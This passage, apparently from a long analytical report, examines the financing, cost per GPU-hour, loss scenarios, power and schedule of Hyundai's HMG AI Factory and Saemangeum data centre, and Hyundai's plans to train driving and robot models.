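The company spends the equity and loans on GPUs and installs them in the data centre. Hyundai Motor, Kia and other group firms pay rent to use them. The rent first covers the company's running costs, such as electricity, staff and presumably space in the building that its sister company owns. The company then pays interest and repays part of the loans. Whatever remains belongs to the owners.

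As a hypothetical example, suppose the company borrowed all 1,763.3 billion won at once at 3% interest and repaid the principal in five equal yearly installments. In the first year it would owe 352.7 billion won of principal and 52.9 billion won of interest. Hyundai's firms would have to pay about 406 billion won in rent that year, plus enough to cover running costs, before the owners received anything.

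The risk to HMG AI Factory and its lenders depends on the terms of the lease. Under a fixed lease, Hyundai Motor and Kia would pay the same rent whether or not they used the chips, and HMG AI Factory would be about as safe as its tenants. If they pay only for the hours they use, the company and its lenders carry the risk of idle chips. The FSC's announcement describes a lease, while AutoEver's phrase "as much as they need" suggests payment by use. The contracts could combine the two, with a minimum payment and an extra charge for heavy use.

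Outside customers could use computing time that the group leaves idle. As of October, Hyundai had not disclosed how it would divide the service between the group and other customers, according to 남, and the November announcement lists only group firms as tenants. There is little reason to expect much outside business, since AutoEver's non-group revenue was under 90 billion won in the first half of the year.

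The rent also creates a conflict of interest, because Hyundai's firms are on both sides of the lease. If they negotiated a rent that was 10 billion won a year lower, they would save 10 billion won as tenants but lose 5.1 billion won of profit, ignoring tax, as owners of 51% of the company. The group would gain 4.9 billion won overall, which the public fund would lose from its share of the profit.

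This has limits. Korean competition law restricts unduly favourable deals between affiliates of a business group, and lenders will want the rent to more than cover the loan payments. But the market price of a GPU-hour varies a lot with the chip, contract length and network quality, so a fair rent is hard to pin down. A minority owner in the fund's position would normally want a pricing formula in the shareholders' agreement.

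### The terms nobody has published

The announcement, as 도 and Choi reported it, includes none of the six terms an outsider would need to judge the deal: the class of the fund's shares, how the fund can sell them, the length of the loans, the interest rate, the collateral and any guarantee from Hyundai. 남's account of AutoEver's filing also includes none of them.

The omission of the share class stands out because Lee reported HD Hydrogen's redeemable preferred shares within a day of the same announcement. If the fund has similar shares in HMG AI Factory, it may recover money before Hyundai's firms do. The "51 to 49" split would then show how much each side paid in, but not which side loses money first.

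The fund also needs a way to turn its 49% stake back into cash. Few investors would buy that stake in a company whose only substantial assets are ageing chips, and a stock-market listing seems far-fetched. Hyundai could agree to buy the stake at a set price, or the company could pay out its remaining cash when the chips reach the end of their useful life. The choice changes the nature of the investment. If Hyundai has promised to buy the shares back at cost plus a fixed return, the fund's 216 billion won is effectively another loan, with Hyundai as the borrower.

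The fund probably charges between 2% and 3%, the range in its 2026 plan, and the private lenders probably charge somewhat more. The loans should be shorter than the working life of the chips, because otherwise the company would still be paying for equipment that no longer earned much rent.

The leases may be worth more to lenders as collateral than the chips. Lenders with a claim on the fixed rent can expect Hyundai Motor and Kia, two large carmakers, to keep paying it, but they would have to find a buyer for any five-year-old GPUs they seized. A long lease that the tenants can't cancel would protect lenders almost as well as a formal guarantee.

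A public guarantee is also possible. The Korea Credit Guarantee Fund, a state institution that guarantees companies' loans, took part in the April agreement on financing for Saemangeum, according to The Financial News' *Hyundai Motor Group to Accelerate Building a ‘Saemangeum Hub’* (2026). The November announcement does not connect the guarantee fund with this loan. If the guarantee fund covered the private lenders' share, the public would carry much more of the risk than the 55% in the table suggests.

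### Illustration: the cost of each GPU

Dividing 2,204.1 billion won by 20,000 GPUs gives 110.2 million won each, or about $82,000 at the exchange rate used for the approval.

That almost certainly pays for more than the chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that the company's Blackwell chips would cost $30,000 to $40,000 each. Newer chips may cost more, but a GPU also needs a server with ordinary processors and memory, cables and switches to connect it to thousands of others, data storage and cooling equipment. Nam described the company's task as obtaining and running "GPUs and other" computing infrastructure, which fits this reading. Neither Hyundai nor the FSC has given a breakdown, so it is an inference that the money covers servers and networking.

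For a rough comparison, Digital Today reported that the Haenam centre will cost about 2.5 trillion won for 15,000 chips, or about 167 million won per chip. That budget includes a building, whereas at Saemangeum Hyundai's other company will provide the building. The difference of 57 million won per chip could plausibly pay for a building with its power and cooling systems, though the two centres may not be buying the same chips.

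The 110 million won figure is therefore not enough to judge whether Hyundai is overpaying or getting a good price, even when compared with the list price of a GPU.

### Illustration: the cost of an hour

A GPU that runs without a break for five years provides 43,800 hours of computing. Spreading 110.2 million won over those hours gives about 2,500 won, or $1.90, per GPU-hour. This covers only the cost of buying the equipment, not interest, electricity, the building, staff or profit, and it assumes the equipment is worth nothing after five years.

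No data centre runs every chip all the time. Chips fail, engineers take machines down for maintenance, and researchers don't always have a job ready when the last one ends. This idle time raises the cost of each hour that the chips are in use.

| Working life | Cost per hour at full use (won) | Cost per hour at 70% use (won) |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2,500 | 3,600 |
| Three years | 4,200 | 6,000 |

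The three-year rows matter because a chip can become uneconomic while it still works. If a newer chip does the same job with half the electricity, the owner of the old one has to cut the rent or leave it idle. Assuming a five-year life is reasonable for Hyundai because its own companies could keep using old chips for less urgent work, such as routine simulations. The same assumption would be more optimistic for a company that rented chips to outside customers.

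Buying the GPUs in phases changes the total but not the hourly cost of a given chip. The company won't have all 20,000 new GPUs running for the same five years, so multiplying 20,000 by 43,800 hours would misrepresent its capacity in any particular year.

Low use could also put the loans at risk. Suppose the company sets its hourly price to recover the 2.2 trillion won over five years of full use, which requires 441 billion won a year after running costs. If tenants pay only for the hours they use and running costs fall proportionally, 70% use would bring in 309 billion won, less than the 353 billion won of yearly principal in the earlier example. With a fixed lease, the company would still collect the full amount, but tenants would pay for chips they didn't need.

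### What the cheap loan is worth

The company saves 10 billion won a year for each percentage point only while the fund's full 1 trillion won is outstanding. If it repays the loan in five equal yearly parts, the annual saving shrinks with the debt to 2 billion won in the last year, for a total of 30 billion won. If it repays the whole loan at the end of the fifth year, the total is 50 billion won.

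Thirty billion won is 1.4% of the package, or about 34 won per GPU-hour over five years of full use, compared with an equipment cost of 2,500 won per GPU-hour. Lowering the fund's interest rate by one percentage point helps about as much as raising use from 70% to 71%. Hyundai can probably save more by keeping the chips busy than by negotiating a lower rate.

The size of the discount depends on which commercial rate the loan is compared with. Suppose the fund charges 3%, while a commercial bank would charge Hyundai Motor 4% and a new chip-leasing company with no guarantee 7%. These rates are invented, but the gap between the two borrowers is realistic. In the first year, the fund gives up 10 billion won compared with lending at Hyundai Motor's rate, or 40 billion compared with lending at the rate for the leasing company, which is the actual borrower.

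The higher figure is right if Hyundai hasn't guaranteed the loan, because a bank would charge the extra interest for bearing the risk. If Hyundai has guaranteed it, the lower figure is closer. The best available evidence would be the rate on the private lenders' 763.3 billion won, since they are lending to the same company. If they charge 4% on the same terms as the fund, the public discount is modest.

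### Illustration: who loses if the company fails

If HMG AI Factory closed and its assets sold for 1.2 trillion won while all its loans were outstanding, the lenders would recover 68% of the 1,763.3 billion won they were owed. They would share the shortfall of 563.3 billion won in proportion to what they lent, and the owners would get nothing. This assumes that the owners have paid in all their equity, the fund and the private lenders rank equally, and nobody has guaranteed the debt.

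The table compares that case with two others. In the middle column, the company has repaid two-fifths of its loans before it fails. In the last column, all the loans are outstanding, but Hyundai's firms have guaranteed them.

| Loss (billion won) | All loans outstanding, no guarantee | Two-fifths of loans repaid, no guarantee | All loans outstanding, Hyundai guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public fund's equity | 216.0 | 146.4 | 216.0 |
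| Public fund's loan | 319.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Private lenders | 243.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyundai affiliates | 224.8 | 152.4 | 788.1 |
| Total | 1,004.1 | 298.8 | 1,004.1 |

In the basic case, the public fund loses 535.5 billion won, more than twice as much as Hyundai's firms, which lose everything they put in but invested much less. A guarantee would move 563.3 billion won of losses from the lenders to Hyundai and leave the fund with only its equity at risk. Whether the package includes one has not been published. It would reduce the public's loss by 319.5 billion won, roughly ten times the 30 billion won effect of lowering the interest rate by one percentage point.

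The fund would do worse if it ranked behind the private lenders, losing 779.3 billion won while they recovered all their money. The public loss would be the same if the fund and the private lenders ranked equally but the Korea Credit Guarantee Fund had guaranteed the private loans.

A sale at 1.2 trillion won would recover 54% of the purchase cost. If the equipment loses a fifth of its original value every year, it falls to that price after a little over two years. By then, a company repaying its loans in five equal yearly parts would have repaid two-fifths of them, as in the middle column, and the lenders would be safe. The severe losses in the first column would occur only if the company went a long time without making repayments or chip prices fell much faster. A forced sale of thousands of GPUs could cause such a fall, particularly if the company failed because demand for them had collapsed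 everywhere.

Hyundai's firms also have strong reasons to keep the company going. They need the chips for their own work, and abandoning it would damage their standing with the banks that finance the rest of the group. A more likely problem is that the group needs less computing than it planned and asks the lenders for more time or the owners for more money.

### Why use a separate company

Hyundai Motor could have borrowed the money itself, bought the chips and shared them with its affiliates. It would probably have paid less interest on commercial loans than a new company would, because it could repay them with income from its other businesses.

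A separate company keeps the public fund out of Hyundai Motor's own shares and also lets several affiliates share one pool of GPUs. If each affiliate bought its own, Kia's might sit idle in a month when Hyundai Motor had jobs waiting. With a shared pool, each affiliate can pay for what it uses, and the company can keep more of the GPUs in use.

The arrangement also spares the smaller affiliates from taking on a large debt. AutoEver's 114.6 billion won contribution equals 6.1% of its shareholders' equity, which implies equity of about 1.88 trillion won. If AutoEver had borrowed the full 1.76 trillion won itself, the new debt would have nearly equaled its equity. As a 26% shareholder, it risks only its contribution, unless it has signed a guarantee. The debt will appear in another Hyundai company's accounts only if that company controls HMG AI Factory under accounting rules.

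Private investors are developing similar arrangements. In August 2026 Nvidia signed memorandums with six investment firms, including Blackstone and KKR, to set up financing platforms for its customers, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Lines Up $500 Billion AI Financing Push* (2026). Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the chips an "investable asset". Nvidia gains when its customers can borrow more, so his view deserves somewhat less weight.

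For Hyundai, the main drawback of a separate company is having to share the profits and some of the control. If HMG AI Factory does well, the fund gets 49% of what remains after loan payments, provided its shares are ordinary ones. Hyundai can keep that amount small by setting a low rent, so the public's return depends more on the lease and the shareholders' agreement than on the 49% stake.

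## The Saemangeum data centre: site, chips, power and schedule

Hyundai plans to break ground on the data centre that will house HMG AI Factory's chips in March 2027 and open it in early 2030, more than three years after the fund approved the money for the chips.

### The site and the 9 trillion won plan

Saemangeum is a stretch of former tidal flats near the port of Gunsan, in North Jeolla Province. The government cut it off from the Yellow Sea with a wall about 33 kilometres long. The whole development covers 409 square kilometres, two-thirds of the area of Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stock Surges and Record-Breaking Investment Unveiled* (2026). Hyundai's site covers 1.124 square kilometres, less than 0.3% of that.

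Hyundai Motor Group (2026) said in its 27 February announcement that it chose Saemangeum for the area's renewable energy and its rail, port and airport links. The group has also been involved in a 99 MW solar farm there since 2021. President Lee wants large companies to invest outside Seoul. At the signing, he thanked Hyundai for a "very bold decision" that could carry considerable risk, according to The Financial News' *President Lee Thanks Hyundai Motor’s Bold Decision, Vows ‘More Aggressive Government Support’* (2026).

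The plan has five parts. The dates below are the ones Hyundai gave in February.

| Part | Budget (trillion won) | Planned size | Construction starts | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI data centre | 5.8 | 50,000 GPUs, in phases | 2027 | By 2029 |
| Solar power | 1.3 | About a gigawatt by 2035 | 2027 | By 2029, presumably for a first phase |
| Hydrogen plant | 1.0 | 200 MW | 2027 | In operation in 2029, then expansion |
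| Robot factory and parts cluster | 0.4 | About 30,000 robots a year | 2028 | 2029 |
| AI hydrogen city | 0.4 | No size given | No date given | No date given |
| Total | 8.9 | | | |

The hydrogen plant will use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Hyundai wants to sell the hydrogen as fuel for trams and buses, among other uses, and to power part of a new town that the government is preparing nearby.

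Hyundai expects the plan to generate 16 trillion won of economic activity and about 71,000 jobs. It based both figures on input-output tables, which show how spending in one industry creates orders in others. The jobs are spread across the country, at businesses such as cement suppliers and the restaurants where their staff eat. Much of this work will end when construction does, because a finished data centre needs few people.

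The data centre's budget of 5.8 trillion won looks too small for 50,000 GPUs. The November package works out at 110.2 million won per GPU, excluding any building. At that price, 50,000 GPUs would cost 5.5 trillion won, leaving less than 300 billion won for the building. Judging by the Haenam comparison, a building with power and cooling would cost about 57 million won per chip, or 2.8 trillion won in total.

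Hyundai may expect later chips to be cheaper, or the budget may cover only some of the 50,000. Costs may also have risen since February, but *현대차그룹, 새만금 AI 데이터센터 SPC 2곳 11월 설립... 내년 3월 착공* (함, 2026) still reported the 5.8 trillion won figure on 30 October.

### One company for the building, another for the chips

Besides HMG AI Factory and the separate company for the building, Hyundai has a solar company, which it set up in September to develop 200 MW of power.

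Separating the building from the chips exposes the public fund to delays it can't control. The fund's 49% stake is in HMG AI Factory, the chip company, which needs the building to open on time. Nobody has announced a public stake in the builder. If the building is a year late, HMG AI Factory will still owe interest on its loans and will have to keep its chips somewhere else. A contract could require the builder to pay for that year, but Hyundai affiliates will be on both sides of the contract, so the group would have little reason to demand full compensation.

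The financing approved in November covers the chips but not the building, which has to be financed separately. 송 reported that Hyundai was still discussing financial support with KDB and other institutions at the end of October. Hyundai could plausibly apply to the National Growth Fund again for the building, since it was already talking to the fund about Saemangeum in February.

### Which generation of GPU

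The figure of 50,000 GPUs is older than the Saemangeum plan. On 31 October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, Hyundai and Nvidia announced an "AI factory" with 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, by Nvidia's Martin, describes it as part of a larger programme to deploy 260,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Korea. Samsung and SK were each to have up to 50,000.

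In October 2025, Hyundai Motor Group (2025) said that the two companies "aim to enable" the training and use of AI models on 50,000 Blackwell GPUs, but it did not announce a purchase order. The companies also signed a memorandum with South Korea's science ministry. Hyundai mentioned an investment of about $3 billion, which was also to support research centres, but did not say who would pay. Even if the whole sum went on GPUs, it would be about $60,000 per GPU, compared with about $82,000 in the November 2026 package.

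Nvidia's Jensen Huang returned to South Korea in June 2026 and met the heads of SK, Hyundai and LG. He repeatedly told them that the country needed more AI infrastructure, according to 홍 (2026), *젠슨 황 "韓, AI인프라 확장 필수"…AI팩토리 구축 협력[젠슨황 방한 4대 키워드①]*. Nvidia sells that infrastructure, so Huang had a commercial interest in giving this advice. He visited Hyundai's headquarters, but the most significant deal of the trip was with SK Telecom, according to Park (2026), *Dream factory*.

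In July, Nvidia still described Hyundai's project as a "buildout with 50,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs". In the same update, it said that Naver, South Korea's largest internet company, and SK would use Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. In August, Jin Eun-sook, the president in charge of IT at Hyundai Motor and Kia, said the group was securing as many GPUs as it needed through its partnership with Nvidia (설, 2026, *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보*).

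Hyundai's public statements became less specific as the purchase approached. At the end of October, 황 described cooperation with Nvidia at Saemangeum only as a possibility. The FSC's November announcement, as 도 reported it, did not name a manufacturer or model. Hyundai hasn't published an order date either.

Nvidia is still the most likely supplier, given the 2025 agreement and Jin's remarks, but it is less certain that the chips will be Blackwell. Blackwell made sense for a purchase in 2025 or 2026, but HMG AI Factory completed its registration only in November 2026 and will probably buy in batches over several years. A buyer in 2028 would need a large discount to choose Blackwell over newer chips that do more work with the same electricity. The first batch could well be Blackwell or Vera Rubin, and the later ones something newer.

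### The construction schedule

In February, Hyundai aimed to complete the data centre by 2029. In August, Jin said it would be in place by 2030, and in October the group announced that it would break ground in March 2027 and begin full service in early 2030. The new dates are compatible with the original target, because a building finished in late 2029 could easily need a few months of testing before customers use it, but they leave no room for delay.

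The early steps have gone to plan. The design review for the building began in September, and the two data-centre companies were due to follow in November. After that, Hyundai intended to complete the detailed design and obtain the main permits before March. Four months is a short time for both, especially if engineers must design the power and cooling systems before anyone has chosen the chips.

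Builders broke ground on the national AI computing centre in Haenam on 3 August 2026 and aim to have 15,000 chips in place by 2028 (김, 2026, *국산 AI 반도체 산업 떠받칠 '국가 AI 컴퓨팅센터' 전남 해남서 첫 삽*). Hyundai is allowing almost three years for its Saemangeum site, which will start with about 20,000 GPUs and may grow to 50,000. Compared with the Haenam schedule, that seems reasonable for the construction work, but the electricity connection may be harder to finish on time.

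### Buying chips before the building opens

Chips lose value even when unused. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly once a year (Faisal, 2026, *South Korea Approves $1.65 Billion for Hyundai to Buy 20,000 GPUs*). At that pace, a GPU that was new when construction began would be about three generations old when the building opened.

The table covers a hypothetical case in which HMG AI Factory bought its GPUs early and stored them until 2030. Each GPU is assumed to cost 110.2 million won, including its share of the equipment, to become obsolete five years after purchase and to run continuously once the building opens.

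| Date of purchase | Age in early 2030 (years) | Useful life left (years) | Equipment cost per hour (won) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2027 | 3 | 2 | 6,300 |
| Early 2028 | 2 | 3 | 4,200 |
| Early 2029 | 1 | 4 | 3,100 |
| Early 2030 | 0 | 5 | 2,500 |

Storing the chips for three years would make each hour of computing two and a half times as expensive and leave the company with no rent to repay its loans.

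The company plans to use other sites in the meantime, which solves the worst part of the problem because the chips can be rented out from the start. But Hyundai has not said where those sites are, how many GPUs they will hold or when they will open.

Finding space for all 20,000 GPUs would be difficult because they would need around 40 MW of electricity, not much less than the 55 MW that NAVER (2026) gives for the first phase of its own Nvidia AI factory. A few thousand is more realistic. The group needs space for some GPUs before 2030 in any case, because Hyundai AutoEver has signed contracts to supply Hyundai Motor and Kia with 304.35 billion won of GPU servers (Akrostec, 2026). That sum would buy about 2,800 GPUs at the November price. These contracts predate HMG AI Factory, and AutoEver's customers may be using the servers for other work.

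Temporary sites also cost money. The company would have to rent space with enough power and cooling, then either shut down the machines and move them to Saemangeum or leave them in place until they wore out. Leaving them would often make more sense, since a GPU bought in early 2027 would have only two useful years left when the Saemangeum building opened. Some of the chips that the fund is financing as a Saemangeum project might then never run there, which would matter for the fund's regional target if the temporary site were near Seoul.

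Hyundai could instead buy the GPUs later. If better chips let the same money buy 30% more computing each year, a purchase in early 2030 would provide 2.2 times as much as one in early 2027. But Hyundai's engineers would go without those GPUs for three years while competitors trained their own driving systems. The sensible compromise is to buy the GPUs the group can use now, install them elsewhere and save most of the money for 2029 and later. AutoEver's staged payments for its shares would fit this schedule.

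### How much electricity the GPUs need

We can estimate Hyundai's power needs from Naver's data centre, which NVIDIA says will expand to 200 MW for roughly 100,000 GPUs, or 2 kilowatts per GPU. This should include each GPU's share of the power for servers and networking. Hyundai's figure could be closer to 3 kilowatts per GPU if Naver's leaves out some of the cooling, or if Hyundai buys chips that use more power.

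The 200 MW of solar panels that Hyundai's new company is to develop will produce far less than 200 MW on average. That number is their maximum output in strong sunlight. Over a whole year, with nights, clouds and winter, panels in South Korea average about 15% of their maximum:

200 MW × 0.15 = 30 MW

The table compares these figures with the 500 MW site that Jin described in August.

| GPUs | Power per GPU (kW) | Total power (MW) | Share of 500 MW | Average solar output as a share of total power |
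|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 | 40 | 8% | 75% |
| 20,000 | 3 | 60 | 12% | 50% |
| 50,000 | 2 | 100 | 20% | 30% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 150 | 30% | 20% |

Even 50,000 GPUs would use less than a third of 500 MW. 설 reported 500 MW as the size of the data centre, but Jin said the group had chosen a site on the scale of 500 MW. A data centre that size could run 250,000 GPUs at 2 kilowatts each. They would cost about 27.6 trillion won at the November price, three times the budget for the whole Saemangeum plan. The 500 MW is therefore probably the most the site could eventually use. It may also include other users such as the hydrogen plant, which at full output would need 200 MW, as much power as 100,000 GPUs.

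Electricity will be a significant expense but will cost much less than the chips. At an assumed price of 180 won per kilowatt-hour, the 2 kilowatts needed for each GPU would cost 360 won an hour, compared with about 2,500 won an hour for the equipment. Running 20,000 GPUs continuously for a year would use about 350 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost 63 billion won.

### Solar panels and the grid

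The 200 MW of solar panels could directly supply at most half of the electricity that the 20,000 GPUs use, even though the panels' average output over the year is 75% of the GPUs' use. A data centre runs at roughly the same level day and night, but the panels are in darkness for about half the hours of the year. On a clear day at noon, they could produce several times what the GPUs need.

Hyundai could store the midday surplus in batteries, but they would have to deliver 560 megawatt-hours to keep 40 MW running through a 14-hour winter night, and the February announcement includes none. The hydrogen plant could absorb the surplus instead. Turning the hydrogen back into electricity would recover only about a third of the original energy, so selling it as fuel is a better use.

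Hyundai Motor Group says its solar farms will provide "reliable, predictable baseload power". Baseload power is available around the clock, which solar panels alone can't provide, however many are built. The group's goal of about a gigawatt of solar capacity by 2035 would raise average output to 150 MW, more than the 100 MW that 50,000 GPUs would need at 2 kilowatts each. Hyundai could then generate as much electricity over a year as the data centre used, sending power to the grid by day and drawing it back at night. It could fairly describe that as matching its consumption with renewable energy, but the data centre would still depend on other power stations after dark.

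The panels also need more land than Hyundai's 1.124-square-kilometre site provides. A solar farm on the ground takes up roughly a hectare per megawatt, so 200 MW would cover about 2 square kilometres and a gigawatt about 10. Saemangeum has that much space, but the panels would have to stand some distance from the data centre, and Hyundai would need power lines to connect them.

The grid connection is therefore the most important part of the power supply, but Hyundai has said very little about it. Neither the February announcement nor 송's account of the October schedule mentions one. To run 50,000 GPUs at night, the site needs a connection of at least 100 MW, plus whatever the hydrogen plant uses. That requires an agreement with Korea Electric Power, the state-controlled grid operator, as well as a substation and large transformers, which can take years to arrive. A delay in any of these could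 leave the finished building unused.

Hyundai will also have to compete for grid capacity. In June 2026 the government announced a plan for 8.4 gigawatts of AI data centres, 84 times what 50,000 GPUs would use. It promised to help projects by SK, GS and Naver with power, water and land, according to 안 (2026), in *서남권 800조원 등 전례 없는 투자"⋯반도체·피지컬AI·AI데이터센터 대도약 [메가프로젝트]*. The same plan includes four semiconductor factories in the south-west, and chip factories use a lot of electricity. Hyundai's smaller request may be easier to meet, but the larger projects will need the same transformers and engineers.

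### Cooling, permits and local objections

GPUs turn almost all their electricity into heat, so a data centre that uses 40 MW has to remove about 40 MW of heat. The latest AI servers pack chips so tightly that fans are often not enough, so many designs carry the heat away in liquid that flows past the chips. The building then releases the heat outside by evaporating water or blowing air over closed pipes.

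Hyundai hasn't announced which cooling method it will use. If it removed all the heat by evaporation, 20,000 GPUs would need about 1,400 cubic metres of water a day and 50,000 would need about 3,500. Closed pipes would use very little water but more electricity, particularly in summer. The choice also limits which chips the building can house later, since adding liquid cooling to a building designed for air cooling is slow and expensive. The chip company and the construction company will have to decide before the detailed design is finished, well before they know which GPUs will be on sale in 2030.

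The ground may add to the cost, because reclaimed land can sink unevenly under heavy loads and engineers usually support large buildings there on piles that reach firmer layers. Salt in the sea air also corrodes outdoor electrical and cooling equipment.

Official support should help the project get permits. In the February memorandum, the government and North Jeolla Province promised administrative help with approvals. On 30 October Hyundai opened an office in Gunsan whose staff will handle site permits, prepare for construction and deal with ministries. The provincial governor, the mayor of Gunsan and the head of the Saemangeum development agency attended the opening. A refusal from any of them now seems unlikely, but the project must still meet technical and environmental requirements.

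Neither 송 nor 함 reported any local objections to the data centre. The wider development has long drawn objections because its sea wall destroyed tidal flats that migratory birds and fishing communities relied on. Courts can still stop a Saemangeum project that has government backing. In September 2025 the Seoul Administrative Court cancelled the basic plan for a new airport there after opponents sued, partly over the risk of bird collisions, and the land ministry appealed. Hyundai had cited airport access as one reason for choosing the site, but a data centre doesn't need an airport. New high-voltage lines are more likely to cause trouble for the project, since residents along their routes often oppose them and the data centre can't run at night without one.

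## What Hyundai plans to do with the computing

Hyundai wants the GPUs mainly for "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines such as cars and robots. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of video and simulated practice, which is why Hyundai needs so many chips.

### Training a car to drive

Older self-driving software splits the job between several programs. One finds the lanes and other vehicles, another predicts where those vehicles will go, and a third follows rules that engineers wrote, but those rules can't cover every situation in Seoul traffic. An "end-to-end" model replaces these programs with one neural network that uses camera and sensor data to set the car's path, steering and speed. Hyundai calls its version Atria AI.

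The process starts with recordings from about 40 Ioniq 5 cars, which drive day and night and each gather more than 80 hours of data a week, according to 최 (2026), in *사람 눈 대신 카메라가 본다…현대차 SDV 테스트카의 자율주행은[현장]*. They carry up to 12 cameras, plus radar, ultrasonic sensors and a lidar, which measures distance with a laser. Together the cars record at least 166,000 hours a year, which would make about 72 billion pictures if each car used 12 cameras taking ten pictures a second.

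Much of the driving data isn't useful. Around half of it shows much the same thing, such as a car holding a steady speed in a straight lane, a developer told 김 (2026) in *카메라 8개로 서울 도심 뚫었다…"자율주행 데이터, 5년 내 경쟁사 추월*. Hyundai therefore uses "hard example mining", in which software picks out situations the current model gets wrong and puts them first in the next round of training, according to 최 (2026) in *자율주행없는 車 안팔린다"…현대차, 엔비디아 협업·아트리아AI 개발로 '투트랙'*.

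The model learns by copying recordings of human drivers. Good drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. A small steering error therefore puts the model in a position it has hardly any training for, where its next error is likely to be bigger. Bad data can also cause mistakes. Lee Ki-beom, a professor at Gachon University, warned that a model may treat the wrong behaviour as correct when lane markings are worn or blurred, according to *광주서 자율주행차 200대 달린다⋯"E2E 전환·데이터 확보 서둘러야* (설, 2026).

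Simulation helps a driving model recover from mistakes and handle rare dangers. With a method called Gaussian splatting, software can turn a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene made of many small, soft-edged blobs of colour, then redraw the street from positions where the car never was. NVIDIA's *Scaling Neural Reconstruction for Closed-Loop Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* describes such a tool. "Closed-loop" means that the model's steering changes what its cameras show next, so it has to deal with the results of its mistakes.

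Developers can also add heavy rain or a sudden obstacle to a simulation without putting anyone in danger. The Saemangeum data centre is to train and test driving models around the clock on both real recordings and simulated hazards like these, 송 reported. But the simulated people and vehicles behave as the developers assume they will, so a model that does well in simulation can still do badly on the street.

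Engineers next install a new version of Atria AI in a test car that has only eight cameras and one radar. They first check in a workshop that the software starts and communicates properly with the car's controls. On the road, a recorder automatically saves the 15 seconds before and after any unexpected event and sends them to a server. Engineers work out what went wrong, add the clip to the training data and put the improved software back in the car. Hyundai calls this cycle a "data flywheel".

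The finished model runs on a computer inside the car, because braking can't wait for a response from a distant data centre. That computer performs up to 400 trillion operations a second, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Atria AI' with 400 Trillion Calculations per Second Races to Catch Up*. Most of the data centre's driving work will therefore be training and simulation, and demand for both can change a lot from month to month.

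42dot, Hyundai's self-driving software company, is also working on a vision-language-action model, which adds a step of reasoning in language between the camera images and the steering. Such a model might read a handwritten "road closed" sign and infer that the car has to turn around. Engineers could also see a stated reason for each decision, although that reason isn't always what caused the action.

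### Training a robot

Self-driving systems can learn from the millions of people who drive every day, but there is no comparable supply of recordings of humanoid robots fitting car parts. Developers can instead train robots in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a workplace with its machines, shelves and parts.

A simulated robot might try to lift a door panel thousands of times. A program scores each attempt, and training makes the successful movements more likely. GPUs can run many copies of the simulation at once, so 1,000 copies running at normal speed give the robot a year of practice in about nine hours.

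A real panel may be heavier or more slippery than the simulated one, so developers usually vary the weight, friction and lighting at random during training. They still have to test the result on a real robot. Hyundai Motor Group's February plan included a Robot Application Center in South Korea for this testing, where it intends to check and train robots before sending them to customers.

Hyundai and Kia already use a digital twin in a factory research lab, which 김 (2026) visited for *AI가 살피고 로봇이 일하네"…현대차·기아 ‘자율운영공장’ 가보니*. One screen showed an AI assistant and the other showed a virtual copy of the lab. The assistant reported four "virtual commissioning" jobs that week, which test production equipment in simulation before it goes into use. Such testing is easier than teaching a humanoid to handle parts, because factory equipment mostly repeats fixed movements.

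Vision-language-action models may matter even more for robots than for cars. A worker could tell a robot to put the small covers in the left-hand tray, and the model would combine the instruction with camera images to produce the arm movements. If this worked reliably, a factory could give the robot a new task without writing a new program. The Saemangeum centre is to train models of this type, as well as the control of robot joints needed for precise movements.

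### What Hyundai will build and what it will buy

In August 2026 Jin Eun-sook, who runs IT at Hyundai Motor and Kia, divided the group's AI work into "upstream" and "downstream". Hyundai will develop the upstream models for cars and robots itself, starting with the large general models they are built on. For downstream work, such as planning, personnel and writing documents, it will use other companies' AI, 설 reported.

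Hyundai already uses AI for office work through an internal service called H Chat Pro, which gives employees access to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. By July it had more than 30,000 active users, about 80% of Hyundai Motor and Kia's general employees, according to Hyundai Motor Group (2026). Office work probably won't need many of the 20,000 GPUs if the outside suppliers keep running those models on their own computers.

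42dot and the Advanced Vehicle Platform (AVP) Division of Hyundai Motor and Kia develop Atria AI together. Park Min-woo runs both and previously worked on self-driving at Tesla and Nvidia, according to Hyundai Motor Group. The robot work centres on Boston Dynamics, the American maker of the Atlas humanoid, which Hyundai acquired in 2021. Boston Dynamics is working with Google DeepMind to put AI models into its robots.

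Jin's division remains a goal, because Hyundai still depends on partners for much of the upstream work. Its first cars with hands-free city driving will use Nvidia's software. According to *정의선 "자동차 넘어 도시까지"…현대차, 피지컬 AI 기업 전환* (송, 2026), Hyundai also plans to build Ioniq 5 cars for Waymo, Google's sister company, which will supply the self-driving technology. These partnerships reduce the risk that Hyundai falls behind, but they also weaken the case for buying so many chips. For example, if Google trains the models for Atlas on its own computers, Hyundai won't need Saemangeum for that.

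### How far the products have got

Carmakers use "Level 2+" for systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel on highways and "Level 2++" for systems that extend this to city streets. These aren't legal categories, and in both cases the driver has to keep watching the road and remains responsible, as 설 (2026) explained in *[정의선 취임 6년] ②공장 안에선 아틀라스, 도로 위에서는 자율주행 AI*. At Level 4, the car drives itself without human supervision, but only within set areas or conditions.

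The dates for private cars come from Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor Group targets hands-free urban driving by 2029*.

| Product | State in late 2026 | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Private cars with Nvidia software | In development | Level 2+ in the first half of 2028, Level 2++ in the second |
| Private cars with Atria AI | Road tests in and around Seoul | Level 2++ in the second half of 2029 |
| Vision-language-action driving model | Tests in simulation | Tests in real cars by early 2027 |
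| Level 4 trial in Gwangju | First car due on 30 November | 200 cars by January 2027 |
| Level 4 trucks | Preparation | Trials on two routes during 2027 |
| Atlas humanoid robot | Training on car-factory tasks | Capacity for 30,000 robots a year by 2028 |

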